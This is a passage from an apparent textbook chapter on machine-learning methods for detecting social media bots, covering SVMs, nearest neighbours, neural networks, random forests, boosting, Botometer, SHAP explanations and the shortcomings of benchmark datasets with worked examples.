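Many boundaries may separate the bots from the humans in a training set. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the one with the widest margin, which is the empty strip between the two classes. A wide margin is meant to leave room for new accounts that differ a little from the training accounts.

If a support vector machine classifies accounts by link share alone, and three humans have shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 while three bots have 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, any cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 separates the two groups. The cut-off with the widest margin is 0.5. Only the accounts at 0.3 and 0.7, called the support vectors, determine this cut-off, so moving the bot at 0.9 to 1.0 would not change it.

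In general, the SVM computes f(x) = w·x + b, the same kind of weighted sum as before, and classifies the account as a bot if the result is positive. Training scales the weights so that the nearest accounts on either side score 1 and −1, which makes the margin 2 ÷ |w| wide. In the example, f(x) = 5x − 2.5 and the margin is 0.4.

Real classes overlap, so the SVM has to tolerate some errors. It measures them with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × f(x)), where y is now 1 for a bot and −1 for a human. An account on the correct side and outside the margin has a loss of zero, however far away it is. Training minimises

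½|w|² + C × (sum of the hinge losses).

If the training data also include a human who mostly shares news and has a link share of 0.6, the old boundary gives this person f = 0.5, on the bot side, and a hinge loss of 1.5. Moving the cut-off to 0.65 classifies everyone correctly but shrinks the margin to 0.1 and raises the weight from 5 to 20. The SVM objective is 12.5 + 1.5C for the old boundary and 200 for the new one, so the old boundary has the lower objective for any C below 125. A small C therefore accepts a few errors in return for a wide margin, while a large C fits the boundary to individual accounts. A large C is risky when labels are noisy, since the "human" at 0.6 may be a bot that fooled the annotator.

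#### Curved boundaries

Purchased followers hardly ever post and spam bots post constantly, with most people in between, so no single cut-off on the posting rate separates bots from humans. One solution is to add the square of the rate as a feature, because a weighted sum of the rate and its square can be high at both ends and low in the middle. With many features, the number of squares and products of pairs of features becomes unmanageable.

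A kernel gets the same effect without computing the extra features. It is a formula for the similarity of two accounts, and the SVM's score becomes a weighted sum of the new account's similarities to the support vectors, with bots counting as positive and humans as negative. The most common choice in bot detection is the radial basis function, or RBF:

K(a, b) = e^(−γ|a − b|²).

The radial basis function kernel, exp(−γd²), equals 1 for identical accounts and falls towards 0 as the distance d between them grows. Suppose the support vectors are a fake follower with a log posting rate of −1, a human at 0.5 and a spam bot at 2, all with equal weight, and that γ is 1 and the constant is 0. The score is the new account's similarity to the two bots minus its similarity to the human, and a positive score means bot. An account at 1.9 has a similarity of 0.99 to the spam bot, 0.14 to the human and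 almost 0 to the fake follower, so it scores 0.85 and the SVM classifies it as a bot. An account at 0.6 scores 0.14 + 0.08 − 0.99 = −0.77 and is classified as human.

γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. If it is too large, each training account affects only its immediate surroundings and the model overfits. Researchers usually try a grid of values for C and γ together and keep the pair that performs best in cross-validation.

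Cresci and colleagues compared an RBF-kernel SVM with logistic regression on 1,950 purchased followers and 1,950 humans. The SVM's curved boundary made it more accurate with both sets of features they tried. With nine features taken from Yang, Harkreader and Gu, several of which describe the follow network, the SVM classified 98.9% of accounts correctly and logistic regression 96.9%. With five simpler features from an older spam study, the figures were 95.9% and 92.7%.

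The AUC values in the same experiment instead favour logistic regression, at 0.996 against 0.989 for the SVM on the nine features. The SVM's AUC equals its accuracy, which suggests that it was calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the underlying scores. If so, the two AUCs aren't comparable.

*Followers or Phantoms?* (2014) also got its best results from an RBF-kernel SVM, on 11,760 purchased followers and the same number of random Twitter users. The study used a large C to keep training errors low. But any bots among the random users were labelled "human", and a large C makes the boundary bend to fit these wrong labels.

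SVMs, like other distance-based methods, need scaled features. They also become slow on large datasets, because a kernel compares accounts in pairs. Cresci's 3,900 accounts form 7.6 million pairs, while the 137,520 gathered by Yang and Varol's team form about 9.5 billion. Reducing the number of features can help both SVMs and logistic regression. Latah describes a study of organised hashtag campaigns in which both gave better results after principal component analysis, which merges overlapping features into a smaller set.

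### k-nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier (k-NN) stores the labelled accounts without further training. To classify a new account, it calculates the distance to every stored one, usually as the square root of the summed squared differences in each feature. It then assigns the majority label among the k closest accounts. The share of bots among them can serve as a bot score.

Nearest neighbours classifies an account by its distances to labelled accounts, so standardising the features can change the result. In one example, a new account is 1,500 days old and has links in 75% of its posts. The classifier compares it with six labelled accounts, including H and B, with k = 3.

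| Account | Label | Age in days | Link share | Raw distance | Standardised distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | Human | 2,400 | 0.10 | 900 | 2.28 |
| P | Human | 1,600 | 0.15 | 100 | 1.74 |
| Q | Human | 1,350 | 0.05 | 150 | 2.04 |
| B | Bot | 200 | 0.80 | 1,300 | 1.86 |
| R | Bot | 900 | 0.85 | 600 | 0.90 |
| S | Bot | 700 | 0.70 | 800 | 1.15 |

On the raw values, the three nearest accounts are P, Q and R, so the vote is two to one for "human", and link share has practically no effect. When both features are standardised, using standard deviations of 703 days for age and 0.35 for link share, the three nearest are R, S and P, and the classification changes to "bot".

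The main setting in a nearest-neighbour classifier is k, the number of neighbours that vote on the label. With k = 1, the classifier copies the label of the closest account, including any mistake. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong at random and that the new account's nearest neighbours are all bots. The classifier then gives the wrong answer 10% of the time with k = 1, but less than 1% of the time with k = 5. A larger k doesn't help if the errors cluster, as they do when one type of bot regularly fools annotators, because the neighbours then share the same wrong label. If k is too large, the vote includes accounts that have little in common with the new one, and the more common class tends to win.

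k-NN also copes badly with many features. Each irrelevant one adds random differences to every distance, until the closest accounts are hardly closer than the rest. Shukla, Jureček and Stamp (2023), in *Social Media Bot Detection using Dropout-GAN*, compared several standard classifiers on MGTAB, a Twitter dataset collected around a debate over Japan's plan to release nuclear wastewater. It has about 10,200 labelled accounts and 788 features, and the standard classifiers did best with only the 50 most informative. Even then k-NN classified 82.9% of accounts correctly, the lowest figure in the comparison, when calling every account human would have been right about 73% of the time. In Cresci's data the method had no such trouble: with only nine features it reached 96.6%, almost level with logistic regression.

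Researchers also use nearest neighbours to prepare training data for other classifiers. Kudugunta and Ferrara (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection*, took 8,386 accounts from the Cresci-2017 dataset and balanced the classes with SMOTE, which picks an account from the rarer class, finds one of its nearest neighbours in that class, and creates an artificial account at a random point between them. They also deleted accounts whose neighbours mostly had the opposite label. Their best result was 99.81% accuracy, from a tree-based classifier. Because the deleted accounts are the hardest to classify, this result is informative only if the test accounts were not filtered in the same way.

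### Multilayer perceptrons

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the basic kind of neural network, is made of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons in the hidden layer take the account's features as inputs, and an output neuron combines their results and applies the logistic function.

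Here is one forward pass, the calculation from features to score, for H and B. The network has two hidden neurons and invented weights.

| Step | H | B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1: follow ratio + link share − 0.5 | −0.48, becomes 0 | 1.60 |
| Neuron 2: posting rate − 0.5 × age in years | −2.69, becomes 0 | 1.33 |
| Output sum: 2 × neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 2 | −2.00 | 2.53 |
| Probability of "bot" | 0.12 | 0.93 |

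Without the cut-off at 0, the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, as in logistic regression. The cut-off lets a feature affect the scores of some accounts but not others. The old newspaper has a follow ratio of −3, so neuron 1 stays at 0 whatever the link share, and the links add nothing to the newspaper's score. The logistic model needed a hand-made feature for this, whereas an MLP can learn such combinations during training.

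#### Training a network

An MLP uses the same log loss and gradient descent as logistic regression, but the program has to trace each error back through the layers, a procedure called backpropagation. B scores 0.926 before rounding, so its error p − y is −0.074. The slope for the weight from neuron 1 to the output is that error times the neuron's value, −0.074 × 1.60 = −0.12. With a step size of 0.1, this weight increases from 2 to 2.012.

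One layer further back, the slope for the follow-ratio weight inside neuron 1 also includes the connecting weight, so it is −0.074 × 2 × 1.30 = −0.19. This raises the follow-ratio weight from 1 to 1.019. H doesn't affect the weights inside either neuron, because both output 0 for H. It only slightly lowers the output neuron's constant.

The program normally works through small random batches of accounts and goes over the whole training set many times. Unlike logistic regression, a network can end up with different weights depending on its starting weights, so two training runs on the same data may classify borderline accounts differently. A network also has more settings to choose: the number of layers and neurons, the step size, the batch size and the number of passes.

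#### Why few labels are a problem

The tiny network above has 13 weights and constants, compared with five in the logistic model. An MLP with 100 hidden neurons and the 1,150 features used by Varol's team would have 115,201, and the team hand-labelled only 3,000 accounts. A model that flexible can memorise its training accounts, including any labelling errors. Common precautions are a penalty on large weights, stopping training when the loss on a separate validation set stops falling, and dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step so that the network can't rely on a few of them.

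Simple models have often performed about as well as more complex ones. Latah reports that one of the earliest comparisons, by Wang in 2010, tested a neural network, an SVM, a decision tree and naive Bayes on six features of Twitter accounts. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent and multiplies together the evidence from each, performed best because it handled noisy data best. In the MGTAB comparison by Shukla and colleagues, a neural network (an MLP) reached 89.2% accuracy and an SVM 88.6%, a difference of roughly six accounts on a test set of about 1,000.

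Kudugunta and Ferrara overcame the shortage of labelled accounts by classifying single tweets. Their 8,386 accounts had written more than 11.8 million tweets, and giving each tweet its author's label provided enough data to train an LSTM, a type of network that processes text word by word. The network also used six numbers, such as the count of hashtags and retweets. Given one tweet at a time, it separated bots' tweets from humans' with an AUC above 0.96. In their text-only version, the layers after the LSTM alone contain about 12,500 weights, more than the number of labelled accounts.

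However, the 11.8 million tweets are not independent examples, because they come from only 8,386 authors. If tweets by the same account end up in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by recognising an author's habits, which would not help it classify a new account. To classify whole accounts, the pair found that they didn't need a deep network, since most standard classifiers passed an AUC of 0.90 with just ten profile features.

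### Choosing among the four

With a few hundred to a few thousand labelled accounts, regularised logistic regression is a sensible starting point because it has few weights to fit and one main setting. An RBF-kernel SVM is worth trying on datasets of the same size if the class boundary seems curved, as in Cresci's data. k-NN needs close labelled neighbours for every kind of account it will classify, which is realistic only with a handful of features. An MLP is worth considering with tens of thousands of labels, or when the researcher wants to include raw text.

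Moderators sometimes have to justify a verdict, for example when a user appeals against a suspension. Cresci and colleagues distinguish "glass-box" models, such as regression, whose workings people can follow, from "black-box" models such as SVMs. With the logistic model, a moderator could explain that B's follow ratio added 1.95 to its score, although a bot operator could use the same weights to work out which features to change. With k-NN, the moderator could show the labelled accounts that decided the vote. A kernel SVM or an MLP needs additional tools to provide either kind of explanation.

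If a researcher needs probabilities, for instance to estimate how many bots took part in a debate, logistic regression again has an advantage. When the penalty leaves out the constant, as it usually does, the average predicted probability on the training accounts equals the share of bots among them. An SVM's scores are unbounded, so the researcher has to convert them to probabilities, typically by fitting a logistic function to the scores of held-out accounts. k-NN gives coarse probabilities, since five neighbours allow only six possible values, and large neural networks tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

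Oentaryo and colleagues chose logistic regression over an equally accurate SVM partly because its probabilities were more meaningful and partly because its results changed less when they used data from longer or shorter periods. However, their weighting of rare classes makes the probability of a rare class too high for the sample as a whole. One can check the probabilities from any of these models by collecting the held-out accounts that scored between, say, 0.8 and 0.9 and seeing whether about 85% of them are bots.

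Speed matters mostly when a detector has to score a whole platform. Twitter once let one user fetch 8.6 million profiles a day. A logistic regression with 20 profile features needs 20 multiplications per account, so a laptop could score that many profiles in seconds. A plain k-NN classifier that stored all 137,520 accounts from Yang and Varol's team would have to calculate about 1.2 trillion distances to score the same profiles. Special indexes reduce that number, but they help less as features are added. An MLP is fast once trained, and the speed of a kernel SVM depends on how many support vectors it keeps.

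Choosing a different method does not make up for missing information. Shukla and colleagues sorted the MGTAB accounts by creation date and found that every method they tested did worst on the newest ones, which had few posts and few contacts to measure. Performance improved markedly only for accounts older than roughly the newest third.

Some researchers combine several methods. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026), a study of bots in an online protest movement, trained a logistic regression, an SVM, a deep network and two tree-based models, and also ran Botometer. It counted an account as a bot only if Botometer and at least one of the five trained models flagged it. This rule keeps a single model's mistake from getting a human counted as a bot, but it excludes any bot that Botometer misses, even if all five trained models flag it.

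## Random forests and other tree-based classifiers

Botometer consists of random forests. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each of which classifies an account through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features. Random forests appear throughout the studies that Rodič reviews, usually alongside boosting, another way of combining trees.

### Decision trees

Training starts with all the labelled accounts in one group and searches for the test that best separates bots from humans. The usual measure is Gini impurity, the probability that two accounts drawn at random from a group, with replacement, have different labels. If p is the share of bots in the group, the impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all the labels agree and 0.5 when half the accounts are bots.

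Suppose there are 100 accounts, half of them bots. The program tries the test "under two years old?", which 45 accounts pass.

| Group | Bots | Humans | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Under two years old | 40 | 5 | 2 × 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.20 |
| Two years or older | 10 | 45 | 2 × 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.30 |

Weighting each group's impurity by its size gives 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.30, so the test cuts impurity from 0.50 to about 0.25. The program repeats this calculation for every possible cut-off on every feature and keeps the one that lowers impurity most. If the best cut-off on link share only lowered impurity to 0.42, the tree would split on age first.

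The search then repeats inside each group. Among the 55 older accounts, a link share above 0.7 might pick out nine accounts, eight of them bots. That leaves 46 accounts with two bots and lowers the overall impurity to 0.14. If training stops here, the tree has three end groups, called leaves, and a new account's score is the share of bots in its leaf. B, the 200-day-old bot from the earlier examples, scores 40/45, or 0.89. H, the 2,400-day-old human who rarely posts links, scores 2/46, or 0.04.

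The ten-year-old newspaper with a link in every post would land in the leaf with the eight bots, but one further test on the follow ratio would separate it from them. A tree can therefore learn by itself, as an MLP can, that links are suspicious only in accounts with few followers. Two cut-offs on the posting rate can also separate silent fake followers and hyperactive spam bots from the people in between. The scale of a feature doesn't matter because a cut-off depends only on the order of the values, so age in days, in years or as a logarithm gives the same tree.

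A test added only to classify one newspaper's account correctly comes close to memorising that account. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf contains only bots or only humans will also memorise the annotators' mistakes. Single trees are also unstable, because swapping a few training accounts can change the first test and everything below it. Researchers can reduce these problems by limiting the tree's depth or by averaging the predictions of many trees.

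### Random forests

Averaging helps only if the trees differ, so a random forest adds randomness in two places. First, each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, which the program makes by drawing accounts at random and putting each one back before the next draw. With 100 draws from 100 accounts, some accounts appear several times and about 37 don't appear at all. The left-out accounts can be used to test that tree.

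The program also tries only a random subset of the features at each split. A common default is the square root of the total, or about 34 out of 1,150. Without this limit, nearly every tree would first split on the same strong feature.

The forest's score is the share of trees that vote "bot", or the average of their leaf scores. If 83 of 100 trees vote "bot", the account scores 0.83. The benefit of averaging has a simple formula. Suppose one tree's score for an account would vary by σ² if the training accounts were a different sample, and the scores of any two trees have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average over T trees is then

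ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ T.

If a single tree's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the correlation between trees' scores is 0.3, averaging 100 trees reduces the standard deviation to 0.11. With a correlation of 0.8, it only falls to 0.18. More trees don't reduce the variance caused by this correlation, so adding more soon makes little difference. Schnebly and Sengupta's *Random Forest Twitter Bot Classifier* compares forests of 10, 20 and 50 trees. Accuracy rose noticeably from 10 to 20 trees but barely from 20 to 50.

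Random forests suit bot data because they can handle features of very different types and scales, such as follower counts in the millions, proportions between 0 and 1, and yes-or-no flags for a default profile picture. They also need little tuning. Katyal trained a forest of 300 trees on profile and account-history features, using default settings and no standardisation, and it reached an AUC of 0.977.

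A random forest of 300 trees is too large for a person to interpret, and it takes longer to run than simpler classifiers. In *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations*, Ferrara (2017) needed to classify 2 million accounts from the debate before the French presidential election. Using ten profile features, a random forest classified 93% of the training accounts correctly in cross-validation, and logistic regression classified 92%. The gap in AUC was larger (0.92 against 0.89), but Ferrara used logistic regression because it was more than ten times faster.

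### Boosting

A random forest grows its trees independently, whereas boosting grows them in sequence, focusing each new tree on the accounts that earlier ones misclassified. Boosted trees are usually small, sometimes with just one test.

AdaBoost does this with weights. At the start, all 100 accounts in the example count equally. The age test misclassifies 15 of them (five young humans and ten older bots), so its error rate ε is 0.15, and its vote in the final decision gets a weight of

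½ ln((1 − ε) ÷ ε) = 0.87.

The program then raises the weights of the 15 misclassified accounts until together they make up half the total. Each then has 5.7 times the weight of a correctly classified account, and the next tree trains on the reweighted data. This makes AdaBoost sensitive to wrong labels. If annotators labeled a bot as human, it gains weight in round after round, because every sensible tree classifies it as a bot and the program counts that as an error.

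Gradient boosting builds up the same kind of sum z that logistic regression uses, one tree at a time. It can start from z = 0, which gives every account a score p of 0.5. The error y − p is then 0.5 for each bot and −0.5 for each human, and the program fits the next tree to these errors. In the leaf for young accounts, which holds 40 bots and 5 humans, the errors add up to 40 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 17.5. The program divides this by the sum of p(1 − p) over the leaf, 11.25, to get 1.56. It adds only a fraction of this to z, say a tenth, so the scores of young accounts rise from 0.50 to 0.54. The scores of older accounts fall to 0.47, and the program computes new errors for the following tree. XGBoost and LightGBM are fast versions of this method.

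Adding trees to a random forest does no harm beyond the extra computing time, but a boosted model with too many trees can start fitting noise. With boosting, the researcher has to choose the number of trees, their depth and the size of each step together.

### BotOrNot

In *BotOrNot* (2016), Davis, Varol and colleagues describe Botometer under its original name. It computed more than 1,000 features for each account from up to 200 of its recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned it. The team collected 5.6 million tweets to train it on bots caught by Caverlee's decoys and about as many humans.

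The system contained seven forests. Six each used one class of features, and the seventh used all the features to produce the overall score. The separate scores let a user see, for example, that an account's timing looked automated while its contacts looked normal.

Varol and colleagues describe the 2017 version, which had 1,150 features in the same six classes. They also tested how well each class performed alone.

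| Class | What the features describe | AUC alone |
|---|---|---|
| User | Profile, settings, account age, activity counts | above 0.9 |
| Content | Length, vocabulary and parts of speech of tweets | above 0.9 |
| Friends | Accounts that retweet or mention the user, or that the user retweets or mentions | above 0.8 |
| Network | Shape of the retweet, mention and hashtag networks | above 0.8 |
| Timing | Gaps between tweets, retweets and mentions | above 0.8 |
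| Sentiment | Happiness, excitement, emoticons | above 0.8 |

The timing feature class has only 24 features (eight statistics for each of three kinds of time gap), while the friends class has about 200. Even so, a classifier trained on any one class achieves much of the performance of one trained on all of them, so the classes largely contain the same information.

Both versions had an AUC of 0.95 on the decoy data, from ten-fold cross-validation in 2016 and five-fold in 2017. In the 2017 test, a forest of 100 trees beat AdaBoost, logistic regression and a single tree. Davis and colleagues warned that 0.95 was probably an overestimate of current performance, because the training data were old. The model trained on decoy data did score lower, at 0.85, on newer accounts that volunteers had labelled by hand.

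Retraining on both collections brought the AUC back up to 0.94, partly because the merged test data again included the easily detected bots caught by decoys. A model trained and tested on only the hand-labelled accounts reached 0.89. With the best threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 15% of the humans and missed 11% of the bots, measured against the annotators' labels. The annotators often disagreed, so some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

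The team read a sample of the disagreements. Human accounts with high bot scores included those that tweeted through connected apps on other platforms, unusually active ones that mostly retweeted, and organisations' accounts shared by several people and programs. People who tweeted in more than one language also scored high, so the team added a version of the classifier that ignores language. BotOrNot also did badly when other researchers tested it on social spambots.

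### Comparing the families on the same accounts

Bot studies measure accuracy on different accounts with different features, so comparing their figures can't show which classifier is best. Several studies made a fair comparison by giving every classifier they tested the same data.

Balestrucci, De Nicola and colleagues (2021), in *A Behavioural Analysis of Credulous Twitter Users*, report results for 19 classifiers on 12,961 accounts from three public datasets, using only the easily collected profile features that Cresci and colleagues chose to detect fake followers. Kellner, Rangosch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Elections Under (Social) Fire?*, compared seven classifiers on 1,379 accounts that had discussed Germany's 2017 election. They described each account with 44 features, tuned each classifier's settings, and repeated ten-fold cross-validation 100 times.

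*Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2020) covers Steemit, a site that pays authors in cryptocurrency. The data had 984 accounts, a third of them bots, and 33 features. Lopez-Joya and colleagues compared 15 classifiers on the Cresci-2017 dataset, using the eight best features. Each study used its own measure, so the numbers in the table are comparable only within a column.

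| Classifier | Balestrucci and colleagues: accuracy | Kellner and colleagues: AUC | Kim and colleagues: F1 | Lopez-Joya and colleagues: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.8% | 0.972 | 0.88 | 99.4% |
| Gradient boosting | – | 0.976 | 0.88 | 99.3% |
| AdaBoost | – | 0.971 | 0.87 | 99.2% |
| Single decision tree | 94.3% | – | 0.77 | 98.8% |
| k-NN | 91.0% | 0.871 | – | 98.2% |
| Logistic regression | – | 0.946 | – | 96.2% |
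| SVM | 68.6% | 0.949 | 0.50 | 96.7% |
| MLP | 85.0% | – | 0.64 | – |

Forests and boosting perform almost equally well. In the German study, the AUC of each varied by about 0.01 between test groups, more than the differences between the methods' AUCs. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025), which uses small patterns of links between accounts as features, also reports only slight differences between XGBoost, a forest and gradient boosting. In the German study, the tree ensembles beat a well-tuned SVM or logistic regression by 0.02 to 0.03 in AUC.

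The SVM's worst results probably have more to do with preparation than with the method. Balestrucci's team tuned only the winning classifier. In *Do you really follow them?* (2019), Balestrucci, De Nicola and colleagues added Botometer's features for the same accounts, and the SVM rose from 68.6% to 98.0%, almost level with the forest's 98.3%. Both 98% figures overstate performance, because the added features included Botometer's own scores and a fifth of the accounts came from the collection that Botometer's developers had labelled by hand. On Steemit, a linear SVM did worse with all 33 features (0.50) than with nine of them (0.73). Unstandardised features with very different scales could explain this.

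The design of some studies also favours trees. Lopez-Joya's team chose its eight features by their importance to a random forest, and acknowledges that this helps the forest. Kellner's team labelled accounts with rules of thumb, such as whether an account ever paused for sleep within 48 hours, and then included the longest break within 48 hours among the features. A tree can reproduce a rule like that almost exactly. In the Steemit study, annotators mostly looked for accounts that wrote ten or more times in a row from the same template, and the most useful features measured how closely an account's posts followed a template.

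The choice of features matters more than the choice of tree ensemble. On Steemit, a forest's F1 was 0.72 with cryptocurrency-transfer features, 0.84 with the template features and 0.88 with all features, where the ensembles differed by about 0.02. In Katyal's data, a forest's AUC was almost 0.15 higher on account features than on text features, while gradient boosting came within 0.002 of the forest on the account features. In *BotShape*, Wu, Ye and Mou (2023) built features from the rhythm of an account's posting over its lifetime and averaged 98.5% accuracy across four kinds of classifier. A broader review, *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026), also concludes that feature quality largely determined how well machine learning worked.

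A random forest is a good default, mostly because it is hard to misconfigure. A researcher who already has a tuned logistic regression would gain more from adding a new source of information about the accounts than from switching to trees.

### Feature importance

Training a random forest also produces a rough ranking of its features. Gini importance adds up how much each feature's splits reduce impurity, averages these totals over the trees and scales them to sum to 1. In the small tree above, age lowered impurity by 0.25 and link share by 0.11, so their importances are 0.70 and 0.30.

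Feature importance scores are easy to misread. They don't show direction, so a high score for account age could mean that either young or old accounts look like bots. Features with many distinct values tend to score higher because they offer more cut-offs to try. When several features carry the same information, the importance is split among them, and each can look unimportant. Varol's team found a lot of this overlap, and a classifier using only the top ten features reached an AUC of 0.90.

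A feature's importance describes how much the forest used it on the training accounts, which may not match how useful it is on other accounts. Schnebly and Sengupta trained a random forest with 12 features on accounts from one dataset and tested it on accounts from another. The follower ratio had the highest importance, 0.26, and the length of the biography had the lowest, 0.004. The forest classified 90.25% of the new accounts correctly. When they kept only five features, such as likes per day and the share of tweets that were replies, accuracy rose to 99.6%. The seven features they dropped, including the follower ratio, made up 65% of the total importance.

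### SHAP values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) explains why a particular account got its score by dividing the difference between that score and the average score among the features. It uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together.

Suppose the average score is 0.50 and one account scores 0.90. Using only the account's age, and averaging over the possible values of everything else, the model would give 0.60. Using only its link share, it would give 0.70. The link share's contribution depends on the order in which the features are added. It adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after age, so SHAP assigns it the average, 0.25. Age gets the average of 0.10 and 0.20, which is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between the account's score and the average score.

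SHAP averages a feature's contribution over every possible order of adding the features. Calculating this directly is impractical with hundreds of features, but there is a faster method for trees. A positive value means that the feature pushed the account's classification towards "bot", so SHAP shows the direction of a feature's effect, which Gini importance does not.

The model that SHAP explains is only as good as its training labels. *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (Shevtsov, Tzagkarakis and colleagues, 2021) applied SHAP to an XGBoost detector for accounts in the 2020 US election debate. The researchers labelled accounts as human when two older detectors, Botometer and BotSentinel, agreed that they were, and as bots when both detectors flagged them or Twitter had suspended them. The SHAP values therefore largely describe how those detectors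 and Twitter's moderators judge accounts.

### What a forest got wrong on TwiBot-20

In *Why a bot is undetectable?* (2024), Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues applied SHAP to a random forest's mistakes. They chose TwiBot-20 because no detector had got much beyond 87% accuracy on it, despite many attempts. Their forest averaged 81.8% in ten-fold cross-validation. The paper's results table covers 1,183 accounts.

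| | Flagged as bot | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled bot | 590 | 50 | 640 |
| Labelled human | 165 | 378 | 543 |

The forest missed 8% of the bots and flagged 30% of the humans as bots. These false positives made up more than three quarters of its 215 mistakes. The paper's text wrongly describes missed bots as the more common error, and its title suggests the same.

The team computed SHAP values for all 215 accounts and grouped the accounts that had similar explanations. Five groups covered 86% of the mistakes, and the team then examined typical accounts in each.

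In one group of accounts, the classifier relied mainly on the average number of links per tweet. The two accounts that the team inspected, one bot and one human, had posted two and three tweets, too few for the average to be informative. Another group, which contained only humans, had the same problem with hashtags and links.

Other mistakes involved accounts with plenty of posts but unusual habits. A bot that covered sports events was misclassified as human because it wrote plain text without links, and a real account was misclassified as a bot because it was promoting an event with a hashtag. One group consisted entirely of humans misclassified as bots because they used many mentions and hashtags. Its typical member was a journalist and activist. The last group was misclassified because of follower and friend counts. It included meme accounts, influencers and political commentators, some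 of which may have been automated at one time, and the team itself found these accounts hard to label.

The team recommends requiring a minimum number of posts before scoring an account, and adding more journalists, streamers and other unusual people to the training data. Both changes address thin or unrepresentative data. Nothing in the five groups suggests that bots had changed their behavior to evade detection, but the study couldn't have shown this. For example, the sports bot's operator may have left out links to avoid detection, or may have had no reason to post any.

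## Testing the detector on accounts it was not built from

In the comparisons so far, a random forest reached 99.4% accuracy on Cresci-2017, and another reached 81.8% on TwiBot-20. Both figures come from cross-validation, so the test accounts came from the same collection as the training accounts.

Cross-validation can hide a serious fault. Suppose a researcher buys 1,000 fake followers from a seller whose accounts all post in Portuguese, and recruits 1,000 Italian students as the human examples. A classifier that checks only the language will get almost every account right in cross-validation, but on Twitter it would flag most Brazilian users as bots. None of the ten test groups can reveal the problem, because they all come from the same collection, in which language happens to separate bots from humans.

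### One yes-or-no test

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, looked for accidents like this in eleven public Twitter datasets. They trained decision trees that apply at most four tests in a row, because a person can read a tree that small and see what it relies on. For a fair comparison, each tree could use only the types of features used by the best published model for that dataset.

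| Dataset | Tests in a row | Accuracy of the small tree | Points behind the best published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 2 |
| 2018 midterm debate | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Caverlee's decoy data | 2 | 0.91 | 8 |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.82 | 5 |
| Retweet bots, 2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 22 |

Checking whether an account has ever tweeted the word "earthquake" is enough to separate humans from bots in Cresci-2017 with 98% accuracy. The humans in that dataset came from an earlier project that collected reports of natural disasters from Twitter users. When somebody tweeted the word, an automated account replied with a question about their situation, and people who answered were evidently human. This is a sensible way to find real people, but it left the human accounts sharing a word that the bots hardly ever used. Hays and colleagues also found a second, unrelated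 test that separates the two classes almost as well.

On TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter has verified an account is about as accurate as the full random forest that Lopez-Joya's team trained. The dataset was collected by starting from well-known users and working outwards through their contacts. Every verified account was automatically labelled human, and other accounts were discarded when the crowd workers disagreed too much. Checking for the badge therefore reproduces part of the labelling procedure.

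The tree for Caverlee's data relies on the date an account opened. Data collection began in December 2009, and few of the spammers had been on Twitter for more than a month by then, perhaps because active spammers soon get suspended. The retweet bots are the main exception in the table. Their discoverers identified them by suspicious retweet timing, which the small tree could not use, so even this gap may not mean that the bots are hard to describe.

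The trees matter because a complex model can, without anyone noticing, learn shortcuts such as searching for "earthquake", which nobody in this debate considers a useful way to detect bots. The model's cross-validation score will look excellent whether or not it has learned them.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

To test whether the patterns found by the small trees hold for bots in general, Hays and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 trees on each dataset in turn and tested it on the rest. They used only four counts that nearly all the datasets contain: followers, accounts followed, posts, and the number of Twitter lists that include the account. Most of the forests did no better than chance on other datasets. A few had a balanced accuracy well below 0.5, which can happen when two datasets have opposite patterns. For example, a forest trained on silent fake followers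 and talkative humans will label hyperactive spam bots as human and quiet humans as bots.

The team then trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out.

| Dataset left out | Balanced accuracy on accounts from the training datasets | Balanced accuracy on the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of tweeters, 2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Retweet bots, 2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
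| Botometer users' corrections, 2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Stock-promoting accounts, 2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Caverlee's decoy data | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Malicious-link spammers, 2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 2018 midterm debate | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Seven of the ten results fall between 0.52 and 0.62. Even the 0.62 result came with a plain accuracy of only 0.32. That dataset has ten humans for every bot, so the two figures imply that the forest caught about 99% of the bots but also flagged about three quarters of the humans.

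Hays and colleagues attribute the three better results to shared data or similar collection methods. This is convincing for the two Cresci datasets, because both contain the same purchased followers, so leaving one dataset out still leaves many of its bots in the training data. It is less convincing for the midterm dataset, which an Indiana team assembled separately from the Italian team that built the Cresci collections.

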